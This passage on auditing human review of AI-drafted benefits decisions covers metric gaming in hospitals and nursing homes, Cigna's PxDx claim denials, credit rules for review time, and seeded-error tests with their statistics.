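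Some English records look altered. CHKS (2016), a health-data company, counted over 300 deaths in emergency departments in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st. A deadline is unlikely to affect when patients die, so at least some of these times probably reflect when somebody chose to close the record. This is compatible with the last-digit test, since a few hundred deaths are a tiny part of millions of visits.

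New Zealand introduced a six-hour target in 2009, and researchers there could compare the official record with another measure. Hospitals did not count time in short-stay units, where staff observe patients before deciding whether to admit them. Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017), in *New Zealand's emergency department target*, calculated the median stay at four hospitals with and without that time:

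| Year | Reported median stay | Median stay including short-stay units |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4.1 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 2010 | 3.7 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 2012 | 3.3 hours | 4.3 hours |

The first year's improvement appears in both columns, so patients did get through faster. After 2010, only the reported stay kept falling, because hospitals were moving patients to places where their time wasn't counted.

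In a second paper on the same hospitals, *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) found spikes in recorded stays just before six hours, which grew between 2009 and 2012. About 10% of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360 minutes, but at one hospital the share reached 24%. Staff at all four hospitals described removing patients who were still in the department from the computer. Both behaviour and record-keeping changed, and false recording increased after the easy improvements had been made.

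Both targets set a maximum time, whereas a reviewer has to meet a minimum. US nursing homes are a closer match, because until October 2019 Medicare paid them largely according to how many minutes of therapy a patient received in a week. The top payment category started at 720 minutes and the next at 500. *Observations on Therapy Utilization Trends* (2014), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that the share of assessments with 720 to 739 minutes rose from 5% in 2005 to 33% in 2013. Patients' needs vary by more than 10 minutes a week, but every top-category assessment at 215 nursing homes fell between 720 and 730 minutes, according to the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence.

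When payment stopped depending on minutes, the spikes disappeared. Rahman, White and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization*, studied 201,084 patients with hip fractures. Before the change, more than 55% of them received just enough therapy for the top category. Afterwards, the distribution was bell-shaped, peaking at 451 to 500 minutes, and therapy fell by about 13%. Patients did not return to hospital more often, and they could look after themselves just as well at discharge.

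The lost minutes made no visible difference either because the therapy had done little good or because some of it had never taken place. Nursing homes reported their own minutes, so the data can't rule out the second explanation. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that found modest cuts in therapy staff after the change, which suggests that at least some of the minutes had been real. In either case, the benefits office's reviewers may find fewer errors in the seconds they add to reach a threshold than the detection curve predicts, because the office measured that curve on people who were using the time to look for errors.

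### Whether a graded rule avoids the problem

A graded rule removes the jump in credit that makes a threshold worth aiming for. The 197th second of review adds 90 percentage points of credit under the cutoff, but less than a tenth of a percentage point on the curve.

The graded rule also gives managers the most credit for dividing review time in the way that finds the most errors. A manager who has 12,700 seconds for 100 similar drafts could give each 127 seconds, and reviewers would find 79% of the errors. The cutoff would give this no credit, so the manager would earn more under it by giving 197 seconds to each of 64 drafts and letting the other 36 through unread, even though reviewers would then find only 58% of the errors.

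Reviewers can still inflate their recorded time under either rule by leaving a draft open while they do something else. If everyone in the 60-second and 150-second groups did this until the timer showed 197 seconds, true detection would stay at 66%, but credited detection would rise from 18% to 81% under the cutoff and from 66% to 82% under the graded rule. The graded rule leaves less to gain, but both rules would end up overstating detection by about the same amount. Because a graded rule gives no special reward for reaching a particular second, false times also need not cluster around one value. Researchers found the problem in hospitals and nursing homes partly because the spikes in recorded times were so obvious, so a graded rule might hide it.

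A graded discount also lets managers give up credit for faster reviews in small steps, none of which looks alarming. Cutting ten seconds from a 197-second review saves the office 2.8 hours a day and lowers detection from 90% to 89%. After ten such cuts, reviews take 97 seconds, detection is 69%, and 6 errors escape each day instead of 2. With a cutoff at 197 seconds, the office would have lost all its credit at the first cut.

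An office that understands what it gives up in this trade may reasonably prefer to spend the hours on something else. But the people who gain from the faster work should not be able to make this trade without others knowing, so the office should set the required detection rate for the whole batch beforehand. A manager could then decide how to divide the time between drafts, but would need someone else's approval to reduce the total review time.

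### A rule that combines the two

The office can use a cutoff where its evidence is weak or the harm is severe, and a graded discount elsewhere. For a review of t seconds, the combined rule is

credit(t) = 0 for t ≤ δ

credit(t) = the smaller of L(t) and the measured ceiling for t > δ

where L(t) is the lower confidence bound of the detection curve, a value that the true detection rate is unlikely to be below. Suppose that the office tested each deadline with 100 faulty drafts, that reviewers found no errors at 15 seconds, and that the results at five of the longer deadlines matched the example curve:

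| Deadline | Errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 15 of 100 | 9% to 24% |
| 60 s | 46 of 100 | 36% to 56% |
| 120 s | 77 of 100 | 68% to 85% |
| 180 s | 88 of 100 | 80% to 94% |
| 240 s | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

A 60-second review would get 36% credit instead of 46%, and a 240-second review 86% instead of 93%. For a 150-second review, the office can use 74%, the midpoint between the bounds on either side. The 100 reviews in the earlier comparison would then get about 58% credit. Allowing for differences between reviewers would reduce the credit further.

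Using the lower bound gives the office less credit when its evidence is weak. If it tests more drafts, the bound moves up towards the curve and the credit rises, even if the reviewers work as before. The resulting estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because the true rate is unlikely to be at its lower bound for every review time at once. If the office wants to compare risks, it should also report the best estimate of 66%.

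The cap matters for reviews longer than any in the test. Some curves have no ceiling, and an analyst who extended one to ten minutes could claim nearly perfect detection. The longest deadline was 240 seconds, so the office should give a ten-minute review the same 86% as a four-minute one.

Severe errors need a separate minimum because the graded credit is an average. Long reviews make up for short ones in the total, but they don't help a claimant whose payment stopped after a ten-second review. For drafts that can change the amount of a payment, the office could keep 197 seconds as the minimum and give shorter reviews no credit for serious errors. But its test supports a credit of only about 82% at that length, and it needs 90%. Even at 240 seconds, it would have to test at least 400 faulty drafts instead of 100 before the lower bound was likely to reach 90%. Until then, it should claim the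 lower figure or add another check, which it needs in any case for wrongly stopped payments.

The minimum should apply only to approvals. A reviewer who finds an error after 40 seconds and rejects the draft has done the job and should not have to wait another two and a half minutes. Similarly, the six-minute minimum for colonoscopy withdrawal excludes time spent removing polyps. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) describes a hospital that asked its 42 endoscopists to take at least seven minutes and recorded compliance only for examinations without treatment.

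### Too much precision for the data

The most serious objection to the combined rule is that it is more precise than the data justify. Two difficulty classes, three severity classes and eight deadlines make 48 combinations. Testing each with 100 faulty drafts would take 4,800 drafts, six times as many as testing the eight deadlines alone. The confidence bounds also account only for chance, and not for a test with the wrong mix of errors or for reviewers who grow less alert when errors are rare. The office can't tell whether a 150-second review should be credited with 73.7% or 72%, so a model that uses 73.7% is falsely precise.

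The office can answer most of this by using a few coarse steps. It could give no credit below 60 seconds, 36% from 60 seconds, 68% from 120 seconds and 86% from 240 seconds. The intervals at those three deadlines don't overlap, so the test results distinguish the steps. The interval at 180 seconds overlaps with both of its neighbours, so that deadline has no separate step. The step sizes come from the office's own test, unlike SPAR-H's tenfold steps.

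With steps, the 100 reviews would earn 55%, slightly less than the 58% they would earn under the smooth version of the combined rule. Raising the time floor to 60 seconds also means the office no longer has to choose between 15% and 4% for 30-second reviews.

A discount with steps brings back thresholds, which people can aim for. Medicare paid nursing homes for therapy on a stepped scale, and therapy minutes clustered just above the 500- and 720-minute thresholds. A benefits reviewer who would have spent 150 seconds on a draft has no reason to go past a step at 120, and if they stopped there, real detection would fall from 84% to 77%.

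The office can limit the damage by giving each step the credit that its shortest review deserves, as the figures above do. If reviewers cluster at 120 seconds and actually spend that time reviewing, they find about 77% of errors, while the model uses 68%. If the office instead gave the step the average credit for reviews of 120 to 240 seconds, the model would overstate the share of errors found as soon as the clustering began.

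Gaming also depends on who is under pressure to reach a step. In the New Zealand hospitals, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues traced the highest levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives. The benefits office should therefore use the steps in the risk model but not in performance targets for its reviewers or managers.

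## Auditing whether reviews meet the floor

The invented benefits office can count a review in its risk model only if someone actually did it. Its software logs a time for every draft, but a draft may have sat open while the reviewer was at lunch. An audit therefore has to check both how long reviewers spent on each draft and whether they found errors in that time. To test whether reviewers find errors, the office places known errors, called *seeded errors*, among real drafts.

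The office should follow a fixed order: define when the review clock starts and stops, log what reviewers do, report review times by severity class, test detection with seeded errors, and then revise or withdraw the reliability credit if the results don't support it.

### What a very short time can prove

The best-known case of very short reviews comes from the US health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match the diagnosis. Former employees said doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

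The 1.2-second figure comes from internal company documents, and ProPublica doesn't explain how it was calculated. If the figure is right, it rules out proper review for nearly all of these claims, even though it is only an average. The doctors would have spent 300,000 × 1.2 = 360,000 seconds in total, or 100 hours, which is enough for two-minute reviews of at most 3,000 claims, or 1%.

A long average doesn't show that reviews meet the floor, because it can hide many short ones. A four-second approval of a single draft shows that no review took place, because nobody can read 240 words and look up four figures that quickly. But a four-minute approval might mean that the reviewer checked everything, read only the AI's summary, or spent the time answering an email.

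A very short review time also doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) later described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The Cigna Group says the software compares procedure and diagnosis codes under published coverage rules, and that a denied claim can be resubmitted with an updated diagnosis code. If the decision requires only comparing codes, the software may be accurate without a doctor's help. A risk model could then credit the software, but it still couldn't credit the doctor's signature.

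Appeals are a poor way to find out how many denials were wrong. According to an estimate in one company document, only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000.

The courts have not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. In the main California case, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. By then the court had dismissed all claims by three of the six plaintiffs. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge found that some claims were brought too late and accepted that the three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

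By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court's schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Hoff reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) that on 30 October 2026 beneficiaries asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million members, apparently in the same case. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

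### Starting and stopping the clock

In the benefits office, review time should run from when the draft appears on the reviewer's screen until the reviewer submits a decision. It includes time spent in the claimant's record, where the reviewer checks the figures, but not time spent waiting for pages to load or writing up corrections.

The live system must time reviews the same way the deadline experiment did, because the 197-second floor for serious errors comes from that experiment's curve. If the experiment started timing once the draft had loaded, but the live system starts when the reviewer clicks to request it, a five-second loading delay means a 192-second review is recorded as 197 seconds and appears to meet the floor.

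Idle time is harder to handle, because software can't easily tell reading from absence. A reviewer may read for 60 seconds without touching the mouse. If the clock paused after 15 seconds without activity, it would record only a quarter of that minute. A 90-second limit would record all of it, but a reviewer could then add 90 seconds to every draft by doing nothing. The office could choose the longer limit and pause the clock whenever the reviewer switches to an unrelated window. The clock will still count some idle time, so the office needs other evidence of what the reviewer did.

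### What to log

For each draft, the log should contain the active time, the pages of the record that the reviewer opened, the decision, and whether the reviewer approved several drafts at once. It should also contain the versions of the AI model and the screen.

A log of which pages the reviewer opened can show that a check didn't happen, even when the review was long enough for one. In the invented log below, each draft has four figures on four different pages of the record, and the reviewer approved all four drafts.

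| Draft | Time open | Active time | Record pages opened | What the office can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 4 s | 0 | Nobody reviewed it |
| B | 600 s | 25 s | 0 | Nobody compared the figures with the record |
| C | 200 s | 200 s | 1 | The reviewer compared one figure at most |
| D | 200 s | 200 s | 4 | The reviewer may have checked everything |

Draft C meets the 197-second floor, but its reviewer can't have found an error in the other three figures. Even draft D may not have been fully checked, because a reviewer can open a page without comparing anything on it.

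When a reviewer approves drafts in a batch, the review time should be divided among them. If a reviewer selects 50 drafts and approves them all after ten seconds, each draft should get 0.2 seconds. Software that gives each one the full ten seconds would record 500 seconds of review in ten seconds of work. Similar overcounting happens if a reviewer opens ten drafts in separate tabs and leaves them open for 200 seconds. Auditors can catch both errors by adding up each reviewer's logged times for the day and comparing the total with the hours that person worked.

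Disabling the "approve" button for 197 seconds to enforce the floor would make the log much less useful, because only short times prove anything and the waiting screen removes them. A reviewer who would have approved a draft after ten seconds now approves it after 197, having checked no more than before. An office that insists on a waiting screen should at least log the first click on the disabled button.

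It would be better to ask reviewers for something they can only produce by checking. The EDPS suggests that operators could record their own judgement before they see the system's. In the benefits office, reviewers could type the four figures from the record before the draft appears, and the software could then compare them with the draft. A reviewer who hasn't opened the record can't do this. However, this method turns the human check into data entry and only helps with errors in those figures.

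### Reporting the whole distribution

The office should report how many reviews fell below the onset time, between the onset and the floor, and at or above the floor. It needs separate figures for each severity class, because the floors differ. Suppose that on one day 100 drafts could change the amount of a payment, with a floor of 197 seconds, and the other 900 have a floor of 65 seconds:

| Type of draft | Under 20 s | 20 s to the floor | At or above the floor |
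|---|---|---|---|
| Can change a payment amount | 5 | 35 | 60 |
| All others | 45 | 90 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 125 | 825 |

Overall, 82.5% of reviews met their floor, but only 60% of reviews of the drafts that could do more harm did. A manager who saw only the total would probably miss this. The office should also split the figures by time of day and queue length, since reviewers may hurry when work piles up. These figures have no sampling error because the log covers every review.

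Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar audit for people who oversee AI systems that write, defend and test software. The audit combines review times, override rates and seeded errors. The paper reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how well the combination works. The audit compares the median review time with the time available, but a median can hide many short reviews. In the log of 100 reviews used to compare the cutoff with the graded discount, the median was 150 seconds even though 40 reviews took a minute or less.

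Override rates have a similar weakness, but a rate of zero can work as an alarm. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. If 2% of drafts are faulty and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the chance of 200 approvals in a row is under 3%.

But a normal override rate doesn't show that reviews are careful. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a reviewer who rejects 90% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones will reject about 67 in total. If this reviewer started to hurry and rejected only 46% of the faulty drafts, the total would fall to about 58. Chance alone could easily cause a change of that size from one day to the next, but the reviewer would now miss about 11 faulty drafts instead of 2.

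### How many seeded errors the office needs

A seeded test measures detection directly. If reviewers find a share p of errors, the chance that they catch all of n seeded errors is pⁿ. At 90% detection, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So if reviewers catch all 29, the office can be 95% confident that they detect at least 90%. A test that allows one miss needs 46 seeded errors for the same confidence.

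The 29-item test takes little effort, but a team with a true detection rate of 95% will fail it about 77% of the time, because passing requires catching all 29 errors. A larger test that allows a few misses gives good reviewers a better chance of passing without making it easier for bad ones. Every test in the following table has at most a 5% chance of passing a team whose true detection rate is 90% or less.

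| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 95% detection | Chance of passing at 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% | Over 99% |

The office has to choose one of these tests before it starts. If it plans for 29 seeded errors, sees a miss and then extends the test to 46, it gives the team two chances to pass. Repeating the test until the team passes is worse. A team that catches exactly 90% of seeded errors and takes the 29-error test every month has about a 44% chance of passing at least once in a year. The office should report every result, including failures.

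An office that only just meets its target will usually fail these tests. On the example curve, a 197-second review detects exactly 90% of errors, so an office using it would fail about 19 times out of 20. With 240-second reviews, which detect 93%, the office would pass the 179-item test about 40% of the time. To show that detection is at least 90%, it needs either a detection rate clearly above 90% or a very large test.

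The required number of seeded errors also depends heavily on severity. For minor errors, where the required detection rate is 50%, catching five out of five is enough. For severe errors, where the rate is 99%, reviewers would have to catch 299 out of 299. Each class needs its own test, because a pooled test would mostly measure detection of whichever kind of error the office seeded most.

A result for the whole office is weak evidence about any one reviewer. If ten reviewers share 179 seeded errors, each gets about 18, and catching all 18 shows only that a reviewer's detection rate is at least about 85%. A reviewer who approves everything would still stand out by missing all 18. The office should look for this even after a good overall result, because the calculations assume that every seeded error is equally likely to be missed, which is false if one reviewer is careless.

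The test should include seeded drafts that reviewers handled quickly. Counting only drafts reviewed for at least 197 seconds would exclude cases where the reviewer found the error early and stopped. It would also exclude rushed approvals, which are part of the process the risk model describes.

Finally, the office must stop every seeded draft before it takes effect, even if a reviewer approves it. Otherwise, real claimants would receive wrong decisions because of the audit.

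### When seeded errors give the wrong answer

Seeding errors raises the share of faulty drafts, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. If the office placed all 179 seeded errors in one day's work, the share would rise from 2% to about 17%. At five a day, it would rise only to about 2.5%, but the test would take 36 working days. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added the mammograms in their hospital experiment slowly to avoid making targets much more common.

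Airport security has a system for doing this continuously. According to the EDPS, threat image projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed each one. The EDPS says this prevents complacency and helps screeners learn, which is plausible, but it gives no detection rates to support the claim. The hospital experiment is better evidence that an organisation can measure misses in live work, although it didn't test whether the added cases kept radiologists alert.

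If seeded errors do keep people alert, detection might fall below the measured rate once the seeding stops. The office should therefore continue seeding errors for as long as it claims the credit.

Immediate feedback helps reviewers recognize errors, but it can also make an audit less reliable by teaching them what is distinctive about seeded errors. They may notice that the test claimants have unusual reference numbers, or that the error is always in the income figure. The catch rate for seeded errors will then rise while detection of real errors stays the same. The office could give immediate feedback on some seeded errors for training and reserve a separate set for the audit, with no immediate feedback. Ghanem recommends treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them, because anyone who learns their contents can prepare for them.

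Sound test drafts can show whether reviewers recognise the test format. The office prepares them the same way as the faulty ones but leaves out the error. If reviewers reject 5% of ordinary sound drafts and 30% of sound test drafts, they are probably reacting to signs of a test instead of checking the figures. Ghanem's test set also includes matched items without flaws.

Seeded errors may simply be easier to find than real ones. A clerk who adds errors by hand will tend to choose obvious ones, such as an extra zero, while the AI may produce a plausible figure from the wrong month. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, measures the difference:

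ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means reviewers miss real and invented errors equally often. Suppose the office collects 100 errors the AI made and puts them back into the workflow with 100 invented ones. If reviewers miss 15 of the real errors and 5 of the invented ones, ρ is 3. A risk model that used the miss rate for invented errors would predict one escaped error a day, when the real number is three.

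Real errors are therefore the best material for the test, but the office can reuse only those that somebody eventually found. The errors that nobody ever noticed are likely to be the hardest to detect, so even a test made entirely of past errors may overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

### Comparing normal load with ample time

A low catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers need more time. To find out, the office can randomly assign similar seeded drafts to two conditions and compare the catch rates. Reviewers have their usual queue in the first condition, while in the second they have a much smaller queue and can spend as long as they like.

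Suppose reviewers catch 77 of 100 seeded errors under normal load and 93 of 100 with ample time. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 26, so the office has good evidence that the workload is causing reviewers to miss errors. If reviewers caught 77 in both conditions, the office would do better to look at the screen, the training or the evidence in the record.

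The two conditions should differ only in workload. If reviewers with ample time know they are in a test, they may try harder, and the office will blame the queue for misses that have another cause. It would be safer to shorten some reviewers' queues on randomly chosen days.

The office should repeat the comparison when the queue is longest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures of systems with many AI agents. Drafting software can cause a smaller version of this problem if its output doubles overnight and the office still has the same ten reviewers.

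### Revising or withdrawing credit

The office should write down in advance what each result will change, because managers will find it harder to give up credit once a project depends on it. The simplest rule is that the approval of an individual draft gets no credit if it fails the log checks, even if the seeded test went well. This includes approvals made in less than the onset time, with no record pages open, or in a batch.

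If the seeded test fails, the model should use the detection rate that the test does support, rather than assume that reviewers find nothing. Suppose reviewers miss 20 of 179 serious errors. They have caught about 89%, but the office can be 95% confident only that detection is at least 84%. With the lower figure, the model predicts 3.2 escaped errors a day instead of 2. The office can accept the higher number, add another check or give reviewers more time.

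When a reviewer seems to approve everything, the drafts they approved need attention as well as the model, because those drafts have already gone out. The ICO expects a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions, and gives one rogue reviewer as an example of when to use it. Someone who approved 100 drafts a day for 20 working days will have let through about 40 errors. Reviewing all 2,000 drafts again at 197 seconds each would take 109 hours.

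The benefits office also needs a way to keep working while it fixes a problem. The ICO suggests having a fallback option and agreeing how long to use it. For example, the office could release only drafts that don't change a payment and handle the rest by hand.

The people who gain from faster work shouldn't be the only ones to run the audit. Besides external audits, the EDPS describes proposals to rotate auditors, so that they don't become too close to the organisation they check, and to have organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

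### The cost to reviewers' privacy

An audit this detailed records reviewers' work almost second by second. Anyone with the log can tell when reviewers take breaks, who slows down in the afternoon, and perhaps who has a health problem that makes reading difficult. Reviewers have privacy rights, and close monitoring can make a job worse even if nobody misuses the data.

Managers can easily use the same data to discourage careful work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group, describes dashboards with a "handle time" of four minutes for requests for advance approval of treatment. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Reviewers who expect their times to appear on such a dashboard have a reason to hurry or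 to manipulate the log.

The office can limit what it collects to the active time, the pages opened and the decision for each draft. It doesn't need keystrokes, webcam images or recordings of the whole screen. It can replace names with codes, report results by team, and let an auditor identify a person only when the results suggest that no checking took place. If it removed identities completely, nobody could find a reviewer who approves everything. It should also delete the detailed records after a set period and keep the summaries.

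### When to measure again

A detection curve describes particular people who check particular drafts on a particular screen. The office should measure again when any of these changes:

| Change | What it may affect | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model or vendor | How many errors there are, and how hard they are to find | Error rate, then detection with errors from the new model |
| New screen or new tool | Onset time, time constant and ceiling | The whole detection curve |
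| New type of draft | Amount of reading and number of checks | Coverage time, then the detection curve |
| New reviewers | Reading speed, lookup speed and knowledge of the rules | Seeded test for the new staff, and the curve if they are a large share of the team |
| Much heavier workload | Time used per draft | Distribution of times, then a seeded test |

Ghanem recommends remeasuring ρ after every change of model or vendor and after any further training. The office should keep each result with the decisions that relied on it, so it can tell which credits are out of date.

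A full test after every software update would be expensive, but a small one can show whether detection has fallen sharply. The office could seed 30 errors and raise an alarm if reviewers miss five or more. If reviewers still detect 95% of errors, the test gives a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If detection has fallen to 70%, the test raises the alarm 97% of the time. It is much less useful for moderate losses, because it would detect a fall to 85% only about half the time.

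Even if there is no alarm, the office shouldn't carry over its old credit in full. With two misses out of 30, it can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is at least 80%, so it should use that figure until it has tested more drafts. Some changes also have no obvious date. Reviewers gradually get used to the software, experienced staff leave one at a time, and vendors may update a model without announcing it. Seeding a few errors in every week's work gives the office a chance to notice these changes before claimants do.
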